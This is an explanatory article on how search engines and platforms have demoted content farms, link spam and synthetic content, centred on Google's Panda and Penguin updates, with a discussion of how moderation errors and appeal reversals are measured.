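# Platform crackdowns on low-quality content as a precedent for governing AI-generated content

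## What platforms do about low-quality content, and how their mistakes are counted

Search engines and social networks decide which pages, posts and videos most people see. Since the early 2000s, they have repeatedly changed their rules and ranking systems to make cheap, mass-produced material less visible. The best-known example is Google's 2011 Panda update, which lowered the ranking of content farms, publishers that mass-produce cheap material chosen to attract search or feed traffic. Platforms later targeted bought links, clickbait headlines and mass-produced video. More recently, they have used much the same tools on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video made wholly or mostly by generative AI.

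The older campaigns are therefore a loose precedent for governing AI-generated content. How far the precedent holds depends partly on how often the platforms made mistakes, which is hard to find out.

### Why cheap volume pays

A website funded by advertising earns a small amount each time someone views or clicks an ad, so its income depends on how many visitors it gets, and search engines send visitors for free. A publisher who can guess what people will search for can write a page for each likely query. A page on unclogging a particular model of sink may earn only a few dollars over its life, but a hundred thousand such pages are profitable as long as the average page earns more than it costs to produce. Publishers can raise the return further through search engine optimisation (SEO), which means changing pages or links, by permitted or forbidden means, so that they rank higher in search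 results.

Feeds also reward volume, but in a slightly different way. A social network typically shows a new post to some users and then to more people if enough of them click, watch or comment. Nobody can predict very well which posts will take off, so a publisher with five hundred cheap posts has many more chances of a hit than one with five careful posts. If the platform shares advertising or subscription income with its creators, the publisher earns money directly from a hit.

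Content farms are vulnerable because they don't control how search engines rank them. When Google announced Panda, Weintraub (2011), in *Google cuts its content farm subsidy*, noted that companies like Demand Media relied on Google for much of their traffic. A search engine can ruin such a company by ranking its pages lower, without deleting any of them.

Unlike outright spam, content farm pages are usually what they appear to be. The article on the sink may be thin and much like dozens of others, but it does cover its stated subject. Spam deceives someone by hiding text from readers, faking popularity with bought links, or leading to a fraud. A platform can write a fairly precise rule against deception, but a rule against thin pages that deceive no one requires judging quality, and reasonable people will disagree about the results.

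The term synthetic content, by contrast, describes how something was made, not how good it is or why someone published it. A content farm can use freelancers or a language model, and an artist can spend weeks on a video made with AI. The overlap is popularly called AI slop, which is low-effort synthetic content published in bulk, though its boundaries are disputed. Sources also define synthetic content differently. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies of 40 social media platforms and counted anything made partly with AI, including much that nobody would call slop.

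### The tools, from labels to bans

Legal scholar Eric Goldman's *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021) lists about three dozen measures that online services have used against users who break their rules. The six that matter most for low-quality content appear below in rough order of severity.

A label gives viewers information about an item, such as that AI made it, and changes nothing else. Demotion lowers the rank or reach of content without removing it, for example when a platform stops recommending a video or lists a page far down in search results. Demonetisation reduces or ends a publisher's share of advertising or subscription revenue while the content stays up. Some services also keep money the publisher has already earned. An upload limit caps how much an account may post or stops it from posting for a time. According to Goldman, YouTube blocks new uploads for seven days after a channel's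 first formal strike. Removal takes the item down, and account termination shuts the publisher out of the platform.

The order is only rough. For a site that gets most of its readers from Google, demoting every page can do more damage than deleting any one of them. The people penalized can also easily miss a demotion, and they cannot contest a penalty they don't know about. Goldman describes the extreme form of demotion, the shadowban, in which account holders still see their posts but nobody else does.

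Services often combine tools. Epinions, a consumer-review site where Goldman was general counsel from 2000 to 2002, let registered users rate one another's reviews. A review with a poor rating earned its author nothing, and only logged-in readers could see it. Goldman writes that this payment rule reduced the number of low-quality reviews because they no longer made money. This is an insider's account of a small site, but it describes an early case of a platform removing the reward for low-quality content while leaving the content up. Just over two-thirds of the platforms that Gao and colleagues examined had an explicit policy on synthetic content in 2025, and most concentrated on disclosure and on material that already broke their general rules. Fewer dealt with earnings, and those were mainly platforms for creative work and knowledge-sharing.

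### One page or the whole site

Most of these tools can apply to a single item or to everything a publisher has. Judging item by item is fairer to a publisher whose work is mixed, but a content farm can publish pages faster than anyone can assess them, and one thin page is weak evidence on its own. A search engine can instead compute a site-wide signal, a score for a whole site that affects the ranking of every page on it. The score combines evidence from thousands of pages and removes the profit from adding more, but it also lowers the ranking of the site's good pages.

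According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, YouTube removes a channel and all its videos after three strikes, after one case of severe abuse, or when the account is dedicated to a violation such as impersonation. A mistaken removal can erase years of a blameless creator's work. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* contrasts two wrongful bans, each of which would count as one mistake in an error count: one of a user who has been inactive for years, and one of a major company that depends on the platform every day.

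### False positives and the base rate

A false positive is acceptable content or a legitimate account that a platform penalises by mistake. A false negative is a rule-breaking item that the platform misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. The base rate is the share of all content that breaks the rules, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

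In an invented example, a platform receives one million uploads and runs a detector that catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 2% of good items.

| | If 10% is spam | If 1% is spam |
|---|---|---|
| Spam uploads | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Good uploads | 900,000 | 990,000 |
| Spam flagged | 95,000 | 9,500 |
| Good items flagged | 18,000 | 19,800 |
| All flagged items | 113,000 | 29,300 |
| Innocent share of flagged items | about 16% | about 68% |

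The detector is identical in both columns. When spam is rare, however, the good uploads so outnumber it that 2% of them comes to more than 95% of the spam. In general, for a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false-flag rate *f*:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces this point in cybersecurity to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that software for detecting network intruders needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful. The same is true of detecting synthetic content. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble of AI-image detectors with a single detector at a base rate of 1%, a plausible figure for synthetic images in a general stream of content. At that rate, 13% of the ensemble's alerts would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's, because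 the ensemble wrongly flags genuine images more than nine times as often.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides the problem. In the invented example with 1% spam, the detector is right about 98% of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) therefore argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, originally required only "indicators of the accuracy", but the European Commission's reporting templates now list all three measures. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected results from the first reports under those templates, which cover the second half of 2025.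 YouTube reported 98.92% accuracy, 86.35% precision and 0.15% recall for its automated moderation of user content. If the three figures describe the same pool of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, the software caught one or two violations in every thousand, and a system that did nothing would have been almost exactly as accurate.

Platforms can make fewer mistakes by judging whole accounts rather than individual uploads. Suppose the invented detector is applied to accounts with 50 uploads each. An account with no spam would get one false flag on average, and an account with only spam would get 47 or 48, so a rule that acts only above ten flags would separate the two almost perfectly. This works only if the detector's errors are independent. If it mistakes an unusual but honest format for spam, it will flag everything a specialist in that format uploads, and the rule will then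 wrongly act against the whole account.

To find out which flagged items were innocent, platforms usually have people re-review regular samples of decisions, according to TSPA. Platforms can estimate the base rate in a similar way. Wei and colleagues report that Facebook does so from a sample of content that users actually saw, so a junk post with no viewers hardly counts. In both cases, the reviewers apply the platform's own rules, so a "mistake" means a departure from those rules. The figures therefore leave out any publisher harmed by the correct application of a bad rule. This omission matters a lot for "low quality" content, though it may matter little for fraud.

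### Appeals as evidence

Outsiders cannot draw such samples themselves, so they tend to look at the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that the platform overturns. Maynard, who analyses official DSA data on a personal blog, found that large platforms reversed their original decision in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. The precision figures in the same round of reports are closer to a self-graded error rate than the reversal rate is, although Maynard calls the reversal rate the nearest thing the law provides to one.

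It is hard to tell from appeals how many videos a platform wrongly removes. Tubefilter (2020), a trade news site, reported that in the last quarter of 2019 YouTube removed 5.9 million videos, users appealed 109,000 of the removals, and YouTube reinstated 24,000 videos, or 22% of those appealed. The number of wrongful removals could have been 24,000, or 0.4% of all removals, if every wrongly removed video was reinstated on appeal, or about 1.3 million if the appealed removals were typical of the rest. Matt Koval, then YouTube's creator liaison, considered the 22% rate healthy because a very high rate would suggest many errors, while a much lower one would suggest that YouTube never corrected its errors. But users appealed only 1.9% of the removals, and the reinstatement rate for those is weak evidence of how many of the other 98.1% were mistakes.

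The number of reversals is probably lower than the number of mistakes. Many people never notice a penalty, do not think the item is worth an appeal, or are not allowed to appeal under the platform's rules. The second reviewer may also misread the policy in the same way as the first. The reversal *rate*, however, can overstate the share of bad decisions, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Atreja et al. (2023), in *AppealMod*, found some evidence of this in a field experiment that added steps to a moderation appeal. Users whose appeals looked more likely to succeed were also more likely to finish the process. Platforms also sometimes restore content out of goodwill or because the user supplied new evidence, and neither shows that the original decision was wrong on the facts available at the time. A spammer who automatically appeals every removal would instead push the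 rate down.

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Outside dispute bodies, which examined a little over 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025, overturned 52% of the cases they closed. Independent reviewers may be less lenient towards platforms, but people who persist that far probably also have unusually strong cases. The two percentages alone are not enough to separate these explanations.

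*Accounting for Trust and Safety*, by three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), shows that the number of genuine reversals on appeal sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who chooses to appeal. In its illustration, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, makes one million removals and reverses 47,000. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were goodwill or otherwise not real admissions of error. The paper is purely theoretical and tests no platform's data. The minimum also holds only if the reversals come from the same batch of removals, which published figures do not guarantee. Google's *Transparency Report* notes that YouTube's quarterly appeals include some against the previous quarter's removals.

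Although reversals are evidence of mistakes, a low count does not show that a platform made few, because the platform can lower the count by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a fall in reversals needs an explanation before anyone treats it as an improvement.

### Six questions for any crackdown

Platforms have announced their crackdowns in very different terms and published very different amounts about them. The same six questions make the episodes comparable.

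1. What was the target? The behaviour that a company denounces in its announcement and the features that its software can detect are often some distance apart.
2. Which tool did the platform use, and did it act on single items or on whole sites and accounts?
3. What effect did anyone measure? A count of removed videos or altered search results records activity. Whether users then saw less of the unwanted material is a separate matter, and an outside measurement of it is worth more than the platform's own.
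4. Whom did the measure harm by mistake, and how badly? Besides false positives this includes collateral damage, the losses that an enforcement measure causes to publishers it was not aimed at.
5. How did the targets respond? Adversarial adaptation, the changes that targets make in order to keep their traffic or income after a new rule, can undo an effect that looked impressive in the first month.
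6. What did the platform disclose, to the public and to the publishers it penalised? Companies have a real argument for secrecy, since a farm that knows exactly which feature lowers its rank can change that feature and nothing else. An honest publisher with the same drop in traffic is left guessing what to fix.

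## Google's 2011 Panda update against content farms

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a ranking change that noticeably altered the results of 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that it wanted to lower the ranking of sites that copied other websites or were "just not very useful", and to raise sites with original research, reporting and analysis. The trade press assumed the target was content farms and first called the change the Farmer update. Google named it Panda after Navneet Panda, the engineer whose breakthrough made it possible, according to *Lookback*, Search Engine Land's history of the update.

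### The farms and their critics

The best-known content farm was Demand Media, whose main site, eHow, published instructions for everyday tasks. *Your Guide to Next Generation Content Farms* (Shaver, 2010) described how the company chose its topics. One algorithm produced bundles of keywords from data on what people were searching for, which keywords advertisers were buying and what other sites already offered. A second algorithm turned the bundles into headlines, and an editor checked each headline before the company offered it to freelancers. Richard Rosenblatt, the chief executive, had found that these assignments could earn 4.9 times as much as ones that editors thought up. In the second quarter of 2010, the company averaged more than 5,700 new articles and videos a day, according to CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*.

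Nicholas Spangler, a laid-off newspaper reporter, described writing for Demand Media in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *In Demand* (2010). On most days he could choose from around 270,000 topics, which typically paid $3 to $15 each. His first article, on the medicinal uses of a plant, took three hours, paid $15 and may have been wrong, because he hadn't spoken to any doctors. He soon looked for easy topics and skimped on research, but still made only $360 in a little over forty hours. A faster writer told him she could make $60 an hour. Demand Media expected every dollar it had spent on written content in the third quarter of 2008 to return $1.58.

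Unlike Demand, which screened its writers, Associated Content required no application. Shaver counted more than 380,000 contributors, and MediaShift (2010) reported that the company paid as little as five cents per piece. Yahoo bought it in 2010 for more than $100 million.

Demand depended on Google for both readers and income. When the company filed to go public in 2010, the journalist Danny Sullivan examined its figures in *Demand Media's IPO*, an article for Search Engine Land. Search engines supplied about 40% of Demand's page views, and Google's advertising services supplied 26% of its revenue in the first half of that year. Sullivan also found two eHow articles titled "How to Apply for a Credit Card Online" and "How to Apply Online for Credit Cards", and could see no reason for the second except to catch a slightly different search. But he thought plenty of Demand's content was good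 and helpful. Spangler made a related point about an assignment on running a pony ride without ponies, saying that no newspaper would ever have covered the subject but somebody had apparently wanted to know.

By the end of 2010, charitable views of content farms were rare. Fortune's *Lack of demand for Demand Media* (2010) called the company's output cheap, substandard and sometimes "hilariously bad", citing an article on how to calculate your age from your date of birth. In *The Future of Search*, Wadhwa told Google's search team that content farms were turning the web into a garbage dump. Some critics suspected that Google tolerated the farms because it shared their advertising revenue. According to the Arizona Daily Star, Matt Cutts, who ran Google's webspam team, said this "could not be further from the truth", and Amit Singhal, who ran its ranking algorithm, said Google had recognised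 the problem more than 15 months earlier.

The farms had exposed two weaknesses in Google's system. One was its reliance on links. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became a court exhibit, explains that Google partly judged a page by how many other pages linked to it. This did not keep out large sites full of useless content, so the engineers had to develop new signals. The other came from a faster indexing system that Google introduced in 2010. Singhal said in an interview excerpted in McGee's *Google Speaks More About The Farmer Update, AKA Panda Update* that Google's spam team had dealt with "random gibberish", but the new system let in a lot of readable, shallow prose.

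A smaller change in January 2011 had little effect on content farms. Cutts wrote in *Algorithm change launched* that it mainly affected sites that copied others' content, and that users might notice a difference in less than half a percent of results. The farms' articles were usually original in the narrow sense that someone had written them from scratch.

### From raters' opinions to a score for the whole site

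About a week after Panda launched, Singhal and Cutts explained to Wired how Google had built it. *Matt Cutts and Amit Singhal Share Insider Detail on Panda Update* (tedster, 2011), a post on a forum for site owners, collects the main passages.

Google began by sending documents to outside raters and asking them questions about trust, such as whether they would be comfortable giving the site their credit card number or giving their children medicine it prescribed. An engineer also wrote a more rigorous set of questions, such as whether the site was authoritative, whether its content could appear in a magazine and whether it had too many ads. The answers gave Google a working definition of low quality.

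People cannot rate the whole web, so the engineers next looked for signals that software could measure and use to reproduce the raters' judgements. They built a classifier, a program that separated sites such as Wikipedia and The New York Times from low-quality sites.

Google did not publish the signals. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), from the same court case, gives some idea of how its engineers usually build one. They take data such as a page's content and structure, users' clicks and raters' labels, and run a regression, which can estimate how strongly each feature predicts a good rating. They also work out the thresholds at which a feature should start to matter. Kim was describing Google's ranking in general, so Panda's own formula may have differed.

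Panda was a site-wide signal. In a 2016 interview quoted in *Lookback*, Gary Illyes of Google said that it measured a site's quality by looking at "the vast majority of the pages" and then adjusted the pages' rankings accordingly. That put honest sites with large, uneven archives at risk along with the farms. Singhal and Cutts told Wired that the classifier was "more cautious with mixed-quality sites", though they did not say how.

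One member of the forum complained that Google had run a "beauty contest", since most raters would call a site authoritative if it showed an old man in a white coat with a stethoscope. This member thought Google should have asked whether people had found what they were looking for and whether it had helped them. The objection has some force, because a rater can tell fairly quickly whether a medical page looks trustworthy but may not know whether it is correct, and software that imitates the rater will have the same limitation.

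Google checked Panda's results against data it had not used to build the classifier, which came from a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked domains, and Google called this "strong independent confirmation" of the benefits to users. The comparison suggests that Panda found many of the sites that annoyed people, but the sample was small and the extension was only a week old. The comparison also measures recall and not precision, so it doesn't show how many of the sites Panda demoted were low-quality.

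### eHow escapes, then falls

The best-known outside figures came from SISTRIX, a company that tracks search rankings. It checked one million keywords before and after the update. It combined each site's rankings with estimates of how much traffic each keyword brings and how often people click on a result in each position. The resulting Visibility Index estimates how prominent a site is in Google's results, not how many visitors it gets.

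Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers* listed how much visibility sites lost. Four of them published articles by large numbers of outside writers: Suite101 lost 94%, Associated Content 93%, EzineArticles 90% and HubPages 87%. Mahalo, another site that critics had called a content farm, lost 84%. A month earlier, its founder, Jason Calacanis, had commented on Cutts's blog post that Mahalo now made fewer pages and spent between $100 and $10,000 on each. Either the new pages were not as good as he believed, or the old ones were still lowering the site's score.

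eHow, the most criticised farm of all, gained. Its visibility rose from 270 to 310, a result that Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, thought might disappoint anyone who had expected a wholesale removal of poor content. The gain was probably not a quirk of SISTRIX's keywords. A rival company, seoClarity, used a different set of 60,000 keywords and also listed eHow among the main winners, while traffic data from the measurement company Compete showed little change.

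Google never explained why eHow escaped. One possible reason is that Demand Media had its articles copy-edited and checked for facts and plagiarism, according to its 2011 annual report (*Form 10-K*), so the classifier may have treated eHow as a mixed site. eHow's rise in the rankings didn't require a higher score, because a site that keeps the same score moves up when its rivals fall.

eHow's escape lasted less than seven weeks. On April 11, Google (2011) extended Panda to all searches in English and, in some "high-confidence situations", began to use data on which sites people blocked. The new signals affected only about 2% of US searches, but Search Engine Land's *Panda Update* reported from SISTRIX's figures that eHow's visibility fell by 66%. The blocking data may explain the drop, since eHow was unpopular with the sort of people who install an extension to block sites, but nobody outside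 Google can confirm this.

Demand Media replied that outsiders had "significantly overstated" the damage to eHow's traffic, according to Search Engine Roundtable, and SISTRIX's *Panda vol. II* (2011) acknowledged that the company would have much more accurate numbers. The company's annual report nevertheless confirms that eHow's traffic declined from the second quarter of 2011, and describes a "substantial reduction" in visits from Google. By November the company had reported a 20% fall in search referrals and a 12% fall in eHow's page views, according to Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media, its writers not so much* (2011).

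Google searches accounted for about 54% of eHow's page views in 2011, so even a precise measure of its losses on Google would overstate the fall in its total audience. This explains some of the gap between 66% and 12%, but the gap is too large for this to be the only reason.

### Innocent sites in the same data

The losers also included sites that few people would call content farms. The table uses another SISTRIX measure, the number of top rankings each site lost across the million keywords. This measure counts every ranking equally, so the percentages differ from those for visibility.

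| Site | What it publishes | Rankings lost | Share of its rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite101 | Articles by freelance writers | 141,469 | 79% |
| EzineArticles | Articles that outside authors submit | 130,231 | 71% |
| HubPages | Articles by independent authors | 102,820 | 67% |
| labnol.org | One man's technology blog | 13,541 | 85% |
| Cult of Mac | News about Apple | 4,535 | 80% |
| cnx.org | Free, open textbooks | 3,657 | 80% |
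| SpringerLink | Academic journals and books | 18,625 | 49% |

By this measure, Cult of Mac and the open-textbook site lost a larger share of their rankings than HubPages did. None of the last four sites fits Google's description of its target. Google probably did not intend to demote them, but the number of false positives is harder to determine because Google never listed the sites it meant to demote. Some of the pages that fell may also have been poor answers to the searches. For example, a SpringerLink page that offers an abstract and a price may not help someone who wants to read the paper.

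*Farmer Update About Sites Not Content*, a post on the search-marketing blog Blind Five Year Old, gives an example of how a site-wide demotion could affect one search. Before Panda, the top result for a search about school bullying was the Bullying Information Center on Education.com, one of the larger sites the update demoted. The blogger doubted that a worried mother was better off without it, and argued that a site with thousands of independent authors would have good pages that Panda treated the same as the bad ones. The example is a single search chosen by a critic of the update, though it was reportedly the first he tried.

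SISTRIX's figures can mislead, however, most clearly in the case of the technology site Ubergizmo. SISTRIX listed it as having lost 73% of its rankings, but Hubert Nguyen of Ubergizmo then posted a chart, based on Google's own data for site owners, in which the site's search traffic had gone up. Both could be right, because a site can fall in hundreds of searches that bring almost no visitors while rising in a few that bring thousands.

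The problem is worse for specialised sites. If the 3,657 rankings cnx.org lost were 80% of its total, it had only about 4,600 before the update, out of a million keywords. A general keyword list includes very little of what people type when they are looking for a chapter on organic chemistry. The evidence is firmer for labnol.org, whose owner, Agarwal, wrote in *Find if a Site is Affected by Google Farmer Update* that his blog was among the small sites whose search traffic had dipped. However, he gave no figure, and "dipped" suggests a smaller loss than 85%.

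The same caution applies to the farms' losses, but these were so large, and appeared in so many separate data sets, that the overall pattern is hard to doubt. WiseGeek, which lost the most visibility in total, also confirmed that its traffic had dropped.

A poll of site owners is weaker evidence still. Search Engine Roundtable's *40% Of SEOs Say Farmer/Panda Hurt Their Sites In Google* (2011) reported that 128 of 313 respondents said they had lost Google traffic, 80 saw no change and 56 had gained. Any reader of the trade news site could respond, and the article noted that people whose sites had been hurt were more likely to do so. If they were four times as likely, a result of 40% would mean that only about one site in seven had lost traffic. Even an accurate count would include low-quality sites that Panda was meant to demote.

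### Subdomains, deleted pages and the end of a business model

Google's first practical advice to site owners was based on Panda's site-wide score. In March 2011, a Google employee wrote on a help forum that poor content on one part of a site could lower the whole site's ranking, and that removing weak pages or moving them to another domain could help the good pages.

*A subdomains fix for Panda* (willybfriendly, 2011) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on how HubPages responded to Panda. In May, the company's chief executive, Paul Edmondson, asked Google's engineers whether he should split the site into subdomains, separately named sections that a search engine can treat more or less as different sites. Cutts replied in June that he might want to try it. Later that month, HubPages began a test by giving Edmondson and several others their own subdomains. Edmondson's articles had lost half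 of their page views after Panda, but within three weeks their page views had returned to their earlier level.

The recovery is striking, but it concerns one author over a few weeks, and Google released a new version of Panda in the same month. If the subdomains were responsible, the articles regained their readers without anyone improving them. On a charitable reading, the change corrected a mistake by letting Google judge a good author separately from thousands of bad ones. But it also made a site's ranking depend partly on where the software drew the site's boundaries, which a less scrupulous publisher could exploit. SEO Book's *Google Says "Let a TRILLION Subdomains Bloom"* predicted a flood of new subdomains. It also complained that Google, after claiming to offer no personal advice about Panda, had given some to a company that had publicly accused it of abusing its power.

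Many other owners deleted pages, often in large numbers. Google later discouraged this and told them to improve weak pages instead. In 2017 Illyes said that pruning a site "definitely does not work" with the current version of the ranking system and might reduce its traffic further, but he accepted that owners who lacked the resources to improve the pages might remove them. Google had changed Panda many times by then, so the original advice may have been right in 2011. Owners who had followed it could not regain their old traffic by following the new advice, and they could not tell which pages had caused the trouble.

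Owners also had to wait to find out whether their repairs had worked. Google released 28 confirmed versions and refreshes of Panda between February 2011 and July 2015. A refresh reapplied the existing signals to the web, and until the next one, a repaired site could still carry its old score. Some companies did not survive that long, and *Lookback* mentions multiple reports of businesses that closed after losing their search traffic.

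Demand Media had more time than most, partly because it also ran a large domain registration business. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2011 was 48% higher than a year earlier, according to *Demand Media 1Q results ease* (2011), and it finished the year with what it called a record financial performance. eHow's share of the company's revenue rose from about 25% in 2010 to 31% in 2011.

Investors were less confident, and by November 2011 Demand Media's shares had lost nearly 69% of their value since the company went public in January. TheDomains' *Demand Media Reports a Loss* (2012) shows that the company withdrew some of its content and, in the last quarter of 2011, cut its investment in content and other intangible assets by 59% from a year earlier, mainly by ordering less for eHow. It later gave freelancers less work and said it wanted qualified people to write within their areas of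 expertise. Story Board's *Demand Media cuts demand for freelance writers* suggests that the old model had simply become less profitable.

eHow's audience shrank more slowly than its visibility had. According to Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*, the site had a peak of 70.5 million US visitors in March 2011, the month after Panda demoted its rivals, and 46.3 million in September 2013. That is a fall of about a third in two and a half years. Panda was probably a major cause, but other things changed over such a long period, including how people used social media.

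### What Google told site owners

Google gave site owners its fullest guidance in May 2011, more than two months after Panda's launch. *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) lists 23 questions an owner could ask about a page. Some came close to describing a content farm, such as whether a site chose its topics by guessing what might rank well, or whether it outsourced its articles to a large number of creators. Others concerned spelling mistakes, excessive advertising and whether the article would belong in a printed magazine. Google said its engineers asked themselves these questions when they wrote ranking algorithms.

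The list described what Google valued, but Google withheld the ranking signals and their weights, and it gave owners neither their site's score nor a list of the pages that had lowered it. Owners could not even be certain that Panda had caused a loss, because Google had made more than a dozen other changes to its ranking since the launch. Google said that some owners were wrongly blaming Panda for the effects of those changes.

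Cutts defended the secrecy in the Wired interview. He accepted that it was fair to tell someone why a site had dropped, but said that Panda contained signals "that can be gamed" and that full transparency would show "the bad guys" how to regain their rankings. That is a reason to hide the formula, but Google could have told an owner that Panda had demoted the site without revealing any signals.

The secrecy also left site owners with conflicting advice from Google. After the Wired interview suggested that heavy advertising could count against a site, several members of the forum, including one who had lost 40% of his US traffic, said that Google's advertising service had just emailed them to recommend more ads.

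Owners had no formal appeal either. In launch week, Cutts told WNYC Studios that a site could ask Google to reconsider a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies. Panda was an algorithm, and Google did not regard its effects as a penalty, so the owner of a demoted site could only post on a web forum that Google's employees read. Google did pass information from the forum to its search team, but this process produced no count of appeals or reversals, which later platforms publish and which provides imperfect evidence of error.

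Google told its critics that search had improved overall. Cutts said that any change would have some losses, "but hopefully a lot more wins than losses". In April the company reported that searchers were finding better results and that many good publishers were getting more traffic. SISTRIX, which had no obvious reason to favor Google, also thought that good content was ranking higher than before, though it offered no measure of quality. Google's claim is plausible, given how poor many of the demoted pages were. Google already paid people to rate search results, so it could have proved the claim by publishing their ratings from before and after the update. Instead it released the share of searches that had changed, 11.8%, which does not show whether the results got better or worse.

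Google made Panda part of its main ranking system in 2015 and returned to scoring whole sites in 2022 with its helpful-content system. Kim, who had started Google's page-quality team in response to content farms, said in 2025 that people still complained most about quality and that AI was making the problem worse.

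## Google's campaign against link spam, and a study of counterfeit sellers

Panda demoted sites for poor pages. Google's next large campaign, the Penguin update of April 2012, targeted sites that cheated to raise their search rankings, often by arranging for other sites to link to them. Much of the evidence against such a site was on other people's websites, where anyone could plant it.

### Why people bought links

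Google treats a link as something like a vote. Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) explains that links between pages help it to judge which ones are reputable and important. This is the basis of PageRank, one of more than 200 signals that Google used to order its results. In its original form, PageRank gives a page *p* this score:

PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

*N* is the number of pages on the web, and *d* is a constant, usually 0.85. The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, and *L*(*q*) is the number of links on page *q*. Each page therefore divides most of its score among the pages it links to. A link is worth most when it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

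The first term gives every page a small minimum score, even if nobody links to it. If such a page contains a single link, it passes on 85% of that minimum, and a thousand such pages together pass on 850 times the minimum. A site owner could therefore raise a site's ranking by buying a few links from respected sites or by having someone generate thousands from worthless ones. Google's rules forbade paid links and link exchanges, but a higher ranking could easily repay the cost.

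### Penguin and the wait for the next release

Google (2012) announced Penguin as a change that would lower the rankings of sites that broke its existing guidelines. Its examples included a page stuffed with keywords and another with garbled text full of links unrelated to the subject. Google said a regular user might notice the change in about 3.1% of English searches, compared with about 12% for the first version of Panda. It put the figure at 5% for Polish searches because Polish results contained more spam. It again kept its signals secret so that people could not game them.

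The announcement covered several kinds of spam, but Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* concluded that the real impact was on sites with too many low-quality links pointing at them. According to Matt Cutts, whom the article quotes, replacing the tenth result might not count as "noticeable", but a change in the top five was more likely to.

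Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time* lists every release with Google's estimate of its reach.

| Release | Date | Searches noticeably affected | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | April 24, 2012 | about 3.1% | – |
| 1.1 | May 26, 2012 | less than 0.1% | 32 |
| 1.2 | October 5, 2012 | about 0.3% | 132 |
| 2.0 | May 22, 2013 | 2.3% | 229 |
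| 2.1 | October 4, 2013 | about 1% | 135 |
| 3.0 | October 17, 2014 | about 1% | 378 |
| 4.0 | September 23, 2016 | no figure | 707 |

The last column mattered a great deal to site owners because, until 2016, a repaired site stayed demoted until the next run, as with the early versions of Panda. An owner who removed every bad link in the week after the October 2014 release waited almost two years for any benefit. The length of the punishment depended on Google's release schedule, not on how serious the site's violations were.

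Such a wait was financially hard for some small firms. Schwartz's *Google's Penguin Update Makes The Wall Street Journal* summarises the newspaper's interviews with several owners. One owner's monthly sales fell from $68,000 to $25,000, and two others lost roughly 30% and 20% of their traffic. Schwartz doubted that Penguin was responsible in every case, since Google had also refreshed Panda twice that month and penalised networks of sites that traded links. Cutts defended the update differently, telling the newspaper that many of the affected sites "had been spamming for a long time", as quoted in Benton Institute's *As Google Tweaks Searches, Some Get Lost in the Web*. Schwartz and Cutts may both be right, but neither gives the number of false positives.

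A reader poll doesn't help much either. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Here Is What It Looks Like To Be Hit By Google Penguin* (2012), almost 65% of about a thousand respondents said that the update had hurt them. In the site's earlier poll on Panda, about 40% said the same, although Panda changed four times as many searches. The most likely explanation is that the site's readers worked in search engine optimisation and more of them had built links than had run content farms.

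In September 2016, Google's Gary Illyes announced that Penguin would work in real time. Google would reassess a page soon after recrawling it, so site owners no longer had to wait for the next Penguin release. Penguin would also adjust rankings according to the spam it found, instead of lowering a whole site. When Search Engine Land asked whether these adjustments applied to single pages, Google replied only that they were finer than whole sites.

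More importantly, the new version of Penguin treated bad links differently. Illyes wrote on Facebook that it had "managed to devalue spam instead of demoting", according to Schwartz in *Google Penguin doesn’t penalize for bad links*. If a site has a hundred honest links and a thousand bought ones, and Google ignores the bought links, the site ranks as though it had only the hundred. Under the old approach, the bought links counted against the site, so it could rank lower than that.

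Ignoring bad links is kinder to people who make mistakes, but it deters spam less. A buyer whose links Google ignores loses only the money and can try again with a different supplier. Illyes said that Google's staff could still take a "harsher action" against someone systematically trying to spam, so the more severe penalty now depended on a human reviewer.

Google also disclosed less after 2016. It no longer confirmed individual Penguin updates or estimated how many searches they affected, because Penguin now ran continuously. Site owners recovered sooner, but they lost the release dates that had helped them work out why their traffic had changed.

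### Bad links as a weapon

A penalty for bad inbound links gives competitors an opportunity to harm a site by buying such links and pointing them at it, a practice known as negative SEO. Google had admitted since at least 2007 that this was possible, but it used to say on its help page that there was "almost nothing" a competitor could do to harm a site's ranking. It later changed the page to say that it "works hard to prevent" such harm. Schwartz found in *Google's New Stance On Negative SEO* that Google had made this change by the middle of March 2012, more than a month before Penguin, although some people took the new wording as an admission that Penguin had made attacks easier.

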